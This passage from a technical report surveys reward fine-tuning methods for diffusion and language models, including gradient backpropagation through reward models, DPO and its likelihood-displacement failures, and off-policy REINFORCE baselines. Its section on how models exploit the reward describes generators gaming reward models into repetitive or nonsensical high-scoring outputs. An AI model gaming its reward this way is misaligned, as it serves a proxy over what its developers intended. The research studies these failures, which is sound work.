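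- **Gradient checkpointing.** The software stores only some of the intermediate results and recalculates the rest during the backward pass. This reduced AlignProp's memory use from about 500 gigabytes to 15, but roughly doubled the computation per training step.

The second obstacle is instability. If each denoising step enlarges the gradient by 10%, 50 steps enlarge it by a factor of about 117. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew with the number of steps, and that stopping the backward pass early worked better. The table shows scores from HPS-v2, which they used both as the training reward and for evaluation.

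| Steps in the backward pass | HPS-v2 score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.270 |
| 50 | 0.303 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |

The DRaFT-LV variant reached 0.354. It adds noise to the finished image several times, denoises each copy in one step, and combines the reward gradients. Training changes the whole image even when the gradient passes through only the last denoising step, because every step uses the same parameters.

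Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that full backpropagation was unstable. Within two epochs, their model produced the same image for every prompt. They got their best results by backpropagating through a random number of steps, between 0 and 50, in each update. This scored 3.30 on HPS-v2 (reported on a scale ten times larger), compared with 3.14 for ten steps and 2.91 for one. The two groups therefore disagree about whether one step is enough. Implementation details may explain some of the difference, since Clark and colleagues found that limiting the size of the gradient greatly helped 50-step training but made almost no difference to one-step training.

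### Early comparisons with reward weighting

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared AlignProp with reward weighting and DDPO, the reinforcement-learning method from the previous section. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method for 100 epochs. The table shows average rewards on new prompts.

| Method | Aesthetic score, new animals | HPS-v2, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.64 | 2.86 |
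| Reward weighting | 6.04 | 2.91 |
| DDPO | 6.82 | 2.93 |
| AlignProp | 8.71 | 3.32 |

Reward weighting raised both rewards above the base model's, but much less than AlignProp did. The choice of weights may have limited its gains. According to the paper, each image's weight is its reward, and if the base model's aesthetic scores cluster around 5.6, those weights are nearly equal.

AlignProp was also faster than DDPO, reaching an HPS-v2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes instead of about 23 hours on the same hardware. Clark and colleagues reported that DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Human raters preferred the quality of AlignProp's images to the base model's in 79% of comparisons, so higher rewards did not simply mean worse pictures. The raters did not compare AlignProp with reward weighting.

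These results are from 2023, and methods that use only reward scores have improved since then. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many methods of both kinds train the model to match the base model's denoising direction plus a push towards higher reward. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate this push. Gradients give estimates with little random noise, but many gradient-based methods score a rough prediction of the final image, which is misleading early in denoising. Score-only estimates are right on average but noisy, especially in the last steps.

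Taking the reward's gradient at the finished image and giving more weight to the early steps improved existing gradient-based methods. But a high reward does not require gradients from the reward model. A score-only method, improved by drawing more samples where they were most useful, reached 0.97 on GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt asks for. It used an estimated one-fifth of the training compute reported for an earlier method.

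### A controlled comparison on robot tasks

Offline reinforcement learning gives a cleaner comparison. It trains a controller on recorded attempts at a task, without new ones. Park and colleagues first trained a value function, Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward of taking action a in situation s. They then kept it fixed and used it to train controllers in different ways:

- Weighted cloning is advantage-weighted regression. It maximises exp(α · (Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a|s) over recorded actions, where V(s) is the baseline and π(a|s) is the probability that the controller takes the action.
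- The gradient method maximises Q(s, μ(s)) + α · log π(a|s), where μ(s) is the controller's own average action. The first term follows the slope of Q, and the second keeps the controller close to the recorded actions.
- Best-of-N selection imitates the data without weights, then samples several actions and takes the one with the highest Q.

They varied the amount of data for the value function and the controller separately and tuned each method for each setting, which took 15,488 training runs. The table shows average scores in all eight environments for one of the ways they trained the value function.

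| Environment | Weighted cloning | Gradient | Best of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Ant in a maze, varied goals | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Ant in a maze, single task | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Walker, standard data | 73 | 81 | 68 |
| Robot arm, from camera images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

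The gradient method's advantage over weighted cloning was largest on the exploratory datasets, which contain varied but mostly poor actions. We would expect this from the one-dimensional example, because copying is most limited when the best action lies outside the data.

Park and colleagues give the same explanation. Weighted cloning can only produce averages of recorded actions, while the gradient method can move beyond them. This limitation adds to the problems of uneven and always-positive weights described earlier. On the exploratory walker data, the cloned controller's actions clustered near zero, while the gradient-trained controller's actions spread much more widely. Weighted cloning also gained less from a better value function. In one maze environment, its results depended mainly on how much data the controller was trained on, whatever the value of α.

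The slope of Q can also help after training. Park and colleagues added a small multiple of it to each action just before the robot acted. This took one extra line of code and improved performance on many tasks.

### Stabilising the gradient

The controllers in that study chose each action in a single step. Many newer ones use flow models, which refine an action over several steps, and this makes backpropagation unstable again. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) avoids the problem by training a separate one-step controller that follows the slope of Q while staying close to a flow model of the recorded behaviour.

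Li and Levine (2026), in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, kept the multi-step model and changed how the gradient travels. Ordinary backpropagation sends it through the model being trained, so any badly behaved slopes in that model multiply from step to step. Adjoint matching sends it through a separate model that only imitates the data. This gives each step its own target:

new velocity = imitation model's velocity + (σ²/2) · (slope of Q carried back to that step),

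where σ is the amount of random noise in that step. Training then minimises a squared error at each step. Its ideal result is the exponentially tilted distribution.

The table shows average scores on 50 simulated tasks.

| Training method for the flow controller | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weighted cloning | 8 |
| Plain backpropagation | 11 |
| Best-of-N selection | 34 |
| Backpropagation towards the tilted distribution | 35 |
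| *Flow Q-Learning* | 36 |
| Adjoint matching | 44 |

Weighted cloning and adjoint matching have the same ideal target, so the difference between their scores of 8 and 44 must come from how closely each gets to that target with limited data and imperfect training. Gradients alone are not enough, since plain backpropagation scored only 11. Best-of-N selection scored 34 without gradients, so the value function's scores contained useful information that weighted cloning did not pass on to the controller. The published results don't include a score for unweighted imitation, so they don't show whether weighting made the controller worse than its starting point.

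Adjoint matching still depends on the quality of the value function. Li and Levine warn that an erratic gradient can destabilise training, so they limited the size of the gradient and used ten value networks.

### How models exploit the reward

Following a network's gradients is also a common way to fool it. Clark and colleagues did this deliberately with an image classifier. They prompted the generator for a mouse but rewarded it when the classifier labeled the image a cat. The trained generator kept the mouse's shape and added cat-like textures.

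The same thing can happen by accident with a reward meant to measure quality. In their experiments with the aesthetic score, images improved at first, but the model eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time. Rewarding images that are hard to compress led to harsh textures and an octopus with more than eight arms. A model trained on human-preference scores added detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. In these cases, the reward rose while variety, realism or adherence to the prompt declined.

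Testing a model with a reward model it wasn't trained on gives a rough idea of how much of its improvement is specific to one scorer. Training one-step DRaFT on HPS-v2 raised the HPS-v2 score by 0.077 over the base model. Training it on PickScore instead raised the HPS-v2 score by 0.018, less than a quarter as much.

Clark and colleagues tried several remedies. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the reward model's connections did not prevent the loss of variety. A bonus for differences between images increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score. Shrinking the LoRA update after training, which moves the model partway back to the base model, limited overfitting to the reward better than early stopping or a KL penalty.

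Methods that don't pass gradients through the reward model can also exploit it. *GARDO* (2025) describes exploitation as a general risk in training image models on rewards, because any reward model imperfectly represents human preferences. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty mostly delays the problem. Models trained with and without the penalty showed similar flaws once they reached similar rewards. Combining several rewards made the flaws less severe but did not eliminate them. Passing gradients through the reward model may simply produce these flaws sooner because it raises the reward faster.

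*Explore or Converge?* (2026) argues that another cause is using the same reward at every denoising step, which ignores the different roles of early and late steps and so encourages repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* adds a reward for keeping the outputs as a group close to the base model's. It reports up to 29% more variety than training with a KL penalty, at the same peak reward.

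### Why text blocks the gradient

Direct backpropagation needs a reward with a useful gradient. A program either passes its tests or fails, and a small change to the model usually doesn't change the result, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Standard image-compression software is not differentiable either, so Clark and colleagues used a differentiable version. A developer can also train a network to predict the reward, but then the generator may exploit that network's errors.

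Even when the reward model is differentiable, text poses a further problem because sampling a token is a discrete choice. Suppose the computer picks "cat" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the probability of "cat". If the number is 0.3, raising the probability from 60% to 61% doesn't change the output, but lowering it below 30% abruptly switches the output to another word. The chosen token therefore has no useful gradient with respect to the model's parameters.

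One workaround is to replace the chosen token with a blend. The Gumbel-softmax method adds a random number g to the log-probability of each token and gives token i a share of

exp((log p_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ),

where τ is a temperature. If two tokens have noisy scores of 1.0 and 0.5, the blend is 62% of the first and 38% of the second at τ = 1, and 99.3% and 0.7% at τ = 0.1. A high temperature gives smooth gradients, but the blend is unlike any text the reward model has seen. A low temperature gives nearly real tokens, but the slope is tiny except when two scores are close, where it can be very large.

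*UniRL* (2025) uses the straight-through version for models that generate images as tokens. This version outputs the most likely token after adding the noise but calculates the gradient as if it had used the blend. The reward model then receives real tokens, but the gradient is only approximate. The reward model also has to accept the generator's tokens in a differentiable form, which is awkward if the two models divide text into tokens differently.

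Some language-model research uses blended tokens without sending a reward gradient through them. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses them in a model's intermediate reasoning but trains with a form of GRPO, which needs only the final score. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) adapted this approach to a chess-playing model. Two settings failed before one was usable, and switching to sampled reasoning tokens immediately lowered the share of legal moves from 48% to 44%.

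### Changing the noise instead of the generator

Another option is to leave the generator alone and change the random noise it starts from. Shin, Yun and colleagues tested this in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026), using a model that turns noise into 1,024 tokens of text in four steps. The reward was a second model's estimate of the probability that the text was about a chosen topic. The second model received the text only after sampling, so the reward gradient could not easily reach the generator.

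The researchers compared their method with two ways of fine-tuning the generator itself. Flow-GRPO uses only reward scores, while FAV-B estimates the reward's slope by making small random changes and scoring the results. Neither backpropagates through the reward model. In the table, perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and entropy measures the variety of tokens within each text.

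| Topic | Method | Reward | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Base model | 0.31 | 42.2 | 5.11 |
| Politics | Flow-GRPO | 0.46 | 2.3 | 0.55 |
| Politics | FAV-B | 0.35 | 2.2 | 0.26 |
| Politics | Noise method | 0.93 | 39.2 | 5.04 |
| Science | Base model | 0.13 | 42.2 | 5.11 |
| Science | Flow-GRPO | 0.59 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| Science | FAV-B | 0.47 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Science | Noise method | 0.94 | 47.5 | 5.14 |

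Fine-tuning the generator raised the average reward, though on politics the gains were small and varied widely between runs. It also made the text so repetitive that its low perplexity no longer indicated fluent writing. An entropy of 5.11 is equivalent to using about 166 tokens equally often, and 0.55 to using fewer than two. Some of FAV-B's outputs were more than 1,000 characters long and consisted only of spaces and percent signs. Such text can still earn a reward because the topic model does not measure whether it makes sense.

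The base model could already write on the topic. When the researchers generated 64 texts and kept the one with the highest reward, the average reward for science was 0.96. The noise method learns to find such outputs without a search. If g(z) is the output from noise z, it aims for noise with the distribution

q(z) ∝ (original probability of z) · exp(r(g(z))/α),

where α is a temperature, equal to 1/β. Passing this noise through the unchanged generator gives exactly the exponentially tilted distribution of outputs. In practice, a second, smaller network learns to turn ordinary noise into this better noise. Running both networks takes 2.2 to 2.6 times as long as running the generator alone.

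Freezing the generator preserves what it has learned, but its outputs can still lose variety or quality. With a reward for compressible images, the noise method halved the variety of one generator's images and lowered their ImageReward score from 0.98 to 0.32. Flow-GRPO lowered the score much further, to −2.00. On a protein-design task, the noise method raised the trained reward, but its proteins were less varied than the base model's and fewer were designable (30%, compared with 44%). The method also cannot produce anything outside the frozen generator's range, so it lacks the main advantage that a gradient had in the one-dimensional example.

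## Do DPO-style objectives avoid the problem?

DPO-style objectives avoid one of the main weaknesses of reward weighting, because they can improve a model using examples worse than its own outputs. But they can also degrade a model, since DPO controls only the relative likelihood of the preferred and rejected outputs. Both can become less likely while the model drifts towards outputs that nobody has judged.

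### The same ideal, fitted differently

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the trade-off that also leads to exponential weights: maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. This β is the reciprocal of the β in reward-weighted regression, so a larger value keeps the model closer to its base. The ideal model is the base model's distribution p₀, tilted by the reward:

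q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Reward-weighted regression on the base model's samples has the same target, including in diffusion models, as Yang and colleagues proved.

Reward-weighted regression approaches q by copying samples in proportion to exp(r/β). DPO instead rearranges the formula to give the reward:

r(y) = β · log(q(y)/p₀(y)) + β · log Z.

Any model therefore implies a set of rewards, which are high for the outputs it makes more likely than the base model does. Calculating Z takes too much computation, but Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. In this report's first example, the base model gave answers B and C probabilities of 30% and 20%, and their rewards were 2 and 3. With β = 1, the ideal probabilities are 29% and 53%. The log-ratios are then −0.03 for B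 and 0.97 for C, which differ by 1, as the rewards do.

The training data are pairs in which a person or a program preferred output y_w to output y_l. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability of this preference is σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Using the rewards implied by the current model p, DPO maximises the likelihood of the recorded preferences:

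m = β · [log(p(y_w)/p₀(y_w)) − log(p(y_l)/p₀(y_l))]

loss = −average of log σ(m).

Reward weighting trains the model toward a reweighted version of the distribution that supplied the samples, so weak samples make the target worse. DPO's ideal result, by contrast, does not depend on how common each output is in the data, provided that the pairs cover every possible output and the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. In practice, the first condition fails because the pairs cover only a tiny fraction of possible outputs.

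### What the gradient adds

The slope of log σ(m) is σ(−m), and the base model's probabilities stay fixed, so the gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−m) · [∇log p(y_w) − ∇log p(y_l)].

The gradient in reward weighting, −w(y) · ∇log p(y), has no counterpart to the second term, which pushes the rejected output down directly.

DPO is also unaffected by any error in the reward that affects both outputs equally. If a reward model scores every answer to one prompt 5 points too high, the preferences between those answers stay the same. With exponential weights and β = 1, that prompt would get about 148 times the weight it should, unless the developer normalised the weights within each prompt.

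The factor σ(−m) shrinks the update as the margin m between the preferred and rejected responses grows. It falls from 0.5 at the start of training, when m = 0, to 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5. A reward weight stays the same however well the model has learned the example. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without this factor could make a language model degenerate.

However, the factor never reaches zero. If the same output is always preferred, as when a correctness check labels the pairs, the loss keeps falling as m grows, so the ideal gap is infinite. Only the shrinking gradient or the end of training then limits how far the model moves.

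### Early comparisons in text

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summarising forum posts, starting from a model trained on human-written summaries. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, and PPO's better in 57%. Training only on the preferred summaries did not significantly improve the starting model.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, examined when training a model away from rejected outputs matters. They used answer length as the reward, which they could measure exactly. When the reward favoured very short answers, which the base model rarely wrote, DPO clearly beat both reward-weighted regression and training on preferred answers alone. When it favoured answers of typical length, all three methods did about equally well.

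In a simpler experiment with ten-token sequences, best-of-n fine-tuning did worse than IPO, a close relative of DPO, but adding a term that lowered the probability of rejected sequences closed most of the gap. On two datasets of preferences between chatbot answers, DPO also raised the reward more than training on preferred answers alone. These comparisons show which methods did better, but they don't show that weighting made a model worse than its base model.

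Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, got less favourable results for DPO. They sampled 20 or 30 solutions per problem from Llama-2-70B-Chat and paired correct ones with wrong ones. They also tried adding ordinary likelihood training on the correct solution:

loss = DPO loss − α · log p(y_w) / (length of y_w).

The table shows accuracy after one round on school arithmetic (GSM8K), multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH).

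| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Correct solutions only | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Correct solutions only, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO plus likelihood | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Plain DPO did better than filtering on the science questions but worse on both mathematics tests. On MATH, it barely changed the base model's accuracy. Applying DPO after training on correct solutions lowered MATH accuracy from 16.8% to 10.5%, even though the preferences were based on correctness.

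Combining DPO with a loss on correct solutions worked best on all three tests. Training only on correct solutions also made wrong ones more likely, almost as likely as the correct ones, probably because solutions to the same problem share much of their text. DPO alone separated the probabilities of correct and wrong solutions on GSM8K but made the correct ones less likely. The combined loss made correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely.

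### Learning from weak examples

A comparison in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) shows DPO's main advantage most clearly. Geng, Ivison and colleagues took a public preference dataset, removed answers written by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, and trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
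|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Preferred answers only | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Training both models to copy the preferred answers made them worse than their base versions, while DPO improved them slightly using the same answers. The preferred answers were weaker than the models' own but better than the rejected ones, and DPO could learn from that difference.

Geng and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on how closely it points in the correct direction. Suppose a student classifier is 80% accurate and two teachers are 67% and 60% accurate. Imitating the better teacher would make the student less accurate. But the difference between the teachers points partly in the correct direction, because the better one is closer to it. The difference also contains some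 of the teachers' errors, but with many dimensions these are mostly unrelated to the student's, so a limited amount of training on this difference helps. Too much training would make the student learn the teachers' errors.

DPO can move a model far beyond its training examples. In one formatting experiment, the base model used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. The model had learned the preference correctly, but the result would be a severe failure if the goal were three headings.

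The method also improved Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which initially averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. One set of pairs combined answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 45.8, with answers from an even smaller model. DPO on these pairs raised Tülu's score to 59.3. Pairs from somewhat larger models raised it to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 reached with a dataset that relied on much stronger models.

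Better examples did not always help. Geng and colleagues tested 21 combinations of model sizes, and two made Tülu worse than its base. In those two, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers and a model with 14 or 32 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. Tülu became less likely to produce either kind of answer during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO taught Tülu to avoid good behaviour because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

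### When the preferred output becomes less likely

DPO's loss on a pair of answers depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, compared with the same ratio in the base model. Suppose a base model gives the preferred answer a probability of 50%, the rejected one 30%, and everything else 20%. A model that changes these to 60%, 5% and 35% has the same loss as one that changes them to 12%, 1% and 87%, because the preferred answer is 12 times as likely as the rejected one in both. But the second model gives most of its probability to outputs outside the pair.

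This would not happen if each answer's score were independent. DPO would raise the preferred answer's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the rest unchanged. But in a real network, the scores depend on shared parameters. Suppose an internal value h affects the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes", and raising h by 1 changes those scores by −1, −2 and +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises h, because that lowers the score of "Never" more than the score of "No". It also raises the score of "Yes".

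| Increase in h | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 1 | 65% | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 23% | 1% | 77% |

The preference for "No" over "Never" grows throughout, but the model ends up usually answering "Yes".

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports this in real models and calls it likelihood displacement. The researchers trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. Sometimes the change was harmless because the probability moved to another spelling of the preferred word.

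The same process can undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse dangerous requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

Their analysis traces the problem to pairs that the model represents in similar ways. For each answer, they add up the model's internal vectors for the successive positions in the text, giving totals a for the preferred answer and b for the rejected one. Their similarity score is

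a · b − ‖a‖².

Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the fall in refusals more effectively than adding a likelihood term. Tajwar and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they trained a small model on one dataset, both the preferred and rejected answers became less likely, but the preferred answers became more likely when a larger model learned from pairs that differed more in meaning.

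A study of speech generation suggests that how strongly DPO pushes the model also matters. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained the speech model CosyVoice to prefer human recordings to its own speech. DPO raised the share of words that speech-recognition software got wrong from 3.87% to 4.59% with β = 0.1 and to 29.78% with β = 0.01. With a smaller β, the model must change much more to reach the same m. For m = 2, the gap between the log-ratios must be 20 with β = 0.1 but 200 with β = 0.01.

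DPO made the human recordings less likely in every case tested. Two other objectives, which score the preferred and rejected outputs separately, made most of the recordings more likely and reduced the error rate to between 3.67% and 3.77%. In some of the other settings, however, the preferred speech became more likely while the model's speech became harder to understand, so likelihood was not a reliable guide to quality.

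### What each half of the gradient does

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured the two halves of DPO's gradient separately. The positive half raises the preferred answer's probability, and the negative half lowers the rejected answer's. The researchers collected the answers that a model gave at the end of training, then checked whether each half was moving earlier versions of the model towards those answers. To do this, they took the dot product of each half's gradient with the gradient for making the final answers more likely.

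On prompts similar to the training data, the positive half accounted for most of the effect. On a different but related set of prompts, the positive half moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the negative half moved it away. These roles later reversed, and the researchers suggest that the negative half's late effect may help DPO generalise to unfamiliar prompts.

Moving away from the final answers is not necessarily harmful, because those answers may not be the best. When the researchers removed the negative half early in training, or the positive half later, the model's answers won fewer comparisons. Each half therefore seems to provide a useful restraint while the other has more influence.

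They then designed a schedule that starts with more weight on the positive half and gradually shifts it to the negative half. The schedule raised win rates over standard DPO on models from three families. This is a little surprising, because it weakens the same restraints that were useful in the removal test. Perhaps a gradual shift preserves enough of them.

### The diffusion version

Diffusion-DPO compares denoising errors instead of likelihoods. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, set out the calculation. Training adds the same amount of noise to the preferred and rejected images, and both the new model and the base model try to predict it. For each image,

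d = ½ · (new model's squared error − base model's squared error),

and the loss for the pair is

−log σ(−β · [d(preferred) − d(rejected)]).

A DPO-style objective for diffusion models rewards the model for predicting the noise better on the preferred image and worse on the rejected one. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that a variant called D3PO takes noisy images from the model's own generation process instead of adding noise to finished images.

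*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) compared Diffusion-DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on SDXL. The table shows ImageReward scores on three sets of prompts.

| Training | Pick-a-Pic | HPS | Parti |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.511 | 0.675 | 0.601 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.583 | 0.700 | 0.695 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.758 | 0.961 | 0.952 |

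Ordinary fine-tuning and Diffusion-DPO both improved on the base model, but Diffusion-DPO improved much more. Ordinary fine-tuning also slightly lowered the aesthetic score on all three sets, while Diffusion-DPO left it unchanged or raised it slightly. In the experiments described earlier, training SDXL on preferred images made it worse, so the effect of this kind of training seems to depend on the training settings.

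Diffusion-DPO has its own version of likelihood displacement. Suppose the squared error starts at 0.10 for both images, then rises to 0.12 for the preferred image and 0.20 for the rejected one. The loss falls, although the model is now worse at both. Fu and colleagues found that both errors tended to rise when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 this way, and that image quality could deteriorate. DPO can also fail on the trained reward, as it did for dog images in the one-step generator experiment described earlier.

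Fu and colleagues' remedy is to weaken the push away from the rejected image when it would harm the preferred one. If a and b are the gradients of the two errors, and λ scales the push away from the rejected image, a small training step of size η changes the preferred image's error by about

−η · (‖a‖² − λ · a · b).

If a · b is zero or negative, the push does not raise the error on the preferred image. If it is positive, the error will not rise as long as λ is at most ‖a‖² / (a · b), which is 0.5 when ‖a‖² = 1 and a · b = 2. Calculating these gradients for every parameter would take a lot of computation, so the method uses gradients with respect to the model's outputs and adds a safety margin. The protection is therefore approximate, but the method improved results for several DPO-style objectives.

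### Fixed pairs go stale

Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which become less relevant as the model changes. Once the model has stopped producing the rejected answers, making them even less likely achieves little, and the pairs contain no examples of new mistakes.

Pang and colleagues tested whether fresh pairs help DPO with the added likelihood term. One round of training reached 73.1% on GSM8K, and doubling the number of pairs from the original model raised this to 74.8%. A second round, with new pairs from the updated model, reached 78.0%. Tajwar and colleagues also found that DPO with fresh pairs beat ordinary DPO, reinforcement learning and reward-weighted methods when the base model rarely produced the best answers, but all the methods performed similarly when it already produced them often.

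Fresh pairs take more work because the developer has to keep generating and judging outputs, which removes part of DPO's appeal. The supply of pairs can also run out. On the science questions, Pang and colleagues obtained about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model no longer gave wrong answers to many of the questions.

New samples do not always fix poor results. Vu and colleagues tried a two-stage method for speech. In the first stage, each preferred example began with expert speech and continued with the model's own. The second stage used complete expert examples and newly generated rejected ones. The method could recover some of the quality that direct training had lost, but it did not consistently improve on the base model.

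## What do negative weights on bad outputs add, and what do they risk?

Weighting each output by its reward minus a baseline gives bad outputs negative weights, so the model can learn from outputs that filtering would discard. Unlike a DPO-style objective, this doesn't require pairing each bad output with a better one. But the loss on a negatively weighted output has no lower bound, and a model that keeps reducing it may break down.

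### When the baseline changes what a model learns

Suppose a model has one adjustable score for each answer y, and p(y) is the answer's current probability. The samples come from a distribution μ with an average reward of r̄. With a baseline b, the average training step changes the score of y in proportion to

μ(y) · (r(y) − b) − p(y) · (r̄ − b).

With on-policy data, μ equals p and b cancels, leaving p(y) · (r(y) − r̄). The baseline then affects only the noise, as *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) explains. Suppose two equally likely answers have rewards of 11 and 10. Without a baseline, the first answer's score rises by 5.5 when that answer is sampled and falls by 5 when the second is sampled. The average change is +0.25, but estimating it takes many samples. With a baseline of 10.5, the first answer's score rises by 0.25 whichever answer is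 sampled.

With off-policy data, b no longer cancels. If b is below r̄, the second term pushes an answer's score down, and the push gets stronger as the answer becomes more likely. If b equals r̄, this push disappears, and scores keep rising or falling at a constant rate for as long as training continues. If b is above r̄, the second term pushes likely answers up further.

This brake is the same penalty that adding a constant to every reward produces, as described earlier. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets it as imitation of the model that supplied the data.

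### Tapering the push on bad answers

Reducing a bad answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% improves the signed loss as much as reducing it from 10% to 1%, so lowering the probability further always improves the loss. In on-policy training, the model soon stops producing the answer and is no longer trained on it, but a fixed dataset still contains the answer, so training keeps lowering its probability.

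*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* proposes TOPR, a method that keeps the full weight of good answers but multiplies the weight of each bad answer by p(y)/μ(y), up to a maximum of 1. If a bad answer had a probability of 1% when sampled (μ) and now has 0.1% (p), it gets a tenth of its original weight. Since (p/μ) · ∇log p = ∇p/μ, training reduces the probability itself, which cannot fall below zero, instead of its logarithm. Applying the same ratio to good answers would make it hard to raise the probability of those that had become unlikely.

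The researchers tested TOPR by training Llama 3 8B on school arithmetic, with 16 sampled solutions per problem and rewards of 1 and −1. None of the methods used a KL penalty.

- Plain signed weights helped at first, but the model then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions were degenerate.
- PPO soon stopped improving because most samples fell outside its clipping range.
- DPO did better than both but not as well as TOPR.
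- Training on correct solutions alone was stable but substantially less accurate than TOPR.

On the harder MATH problems, TOPR almost doubled the base model's one-attempt accuracy.

Removing the cap on the ratio made no difference under the default settings. In a harsher test, with 60% wrong answers and a much looser limit on gradient size, the uncapped version made the model worse than its base. By the end, 31% of its reasoning was bad, compared with 12% for the base model. TOPR still improved on the base model.

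The best results came when correct answers carried only 10% to 20% of the total absolute weight. If half of the answers are correct, a baseline of 0.8 gives them 10%, because each correct answer has a weight of 0.2 and each wrong one −1.8. The researchers also tried keeping one correct solution per problem and filling the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. Over repeated rounds, this reached 79.6% on school arithmetic, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling. It worked less well in early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

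### How high can the baseline be?

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, tried a simpler remedy. They used no probability ratios and changed only the baseline. They proved that, for a model with one score per answer and a baseline below r̄, training ends at

p(y) = max(0, μ(y) · (r(y) − b) − τ) / (r̄ − b),

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The table applies this formula to data with an average reward of 0.58.

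| Baseline | Good answer (reward 0.8) | Best answer (reward 1) | Bad answer (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.58 |
| −1 | 68% | 13% | 19% | 0.67 |
| 0 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 9% | 0% | 0.82 |
| 0.4 to 0.58 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |

A baseline of 0 gives ordinary linear weighting, which keeps the best answer, so repeated rounds can eventually make it dominant. With a baseline of 0.4 or more, the best answer disappears in the first round because it was rare, and later rounds cannot bring it back. A baseline below r̄ never lowers the average reward, though a very low one improves it slowly. A baseline at or above r̄ has no such guarantee.

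The language-model experiments fit this theory. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems, drawing new samples only every 250 steps. Accuracy tended to improve as the baseline approached the average reward from below. With the baseline at or above the average, training and test accuracy collapsed, faster with higher baselines. All seven Llama 8B runs with the baseline at the average collapsed, while lowering it by 0.1 made training more stable. The theory for a single prompt predicts a loss of variety rather than accuracy, but the researchers suggest that a language model needs that variety to handle many different problems.

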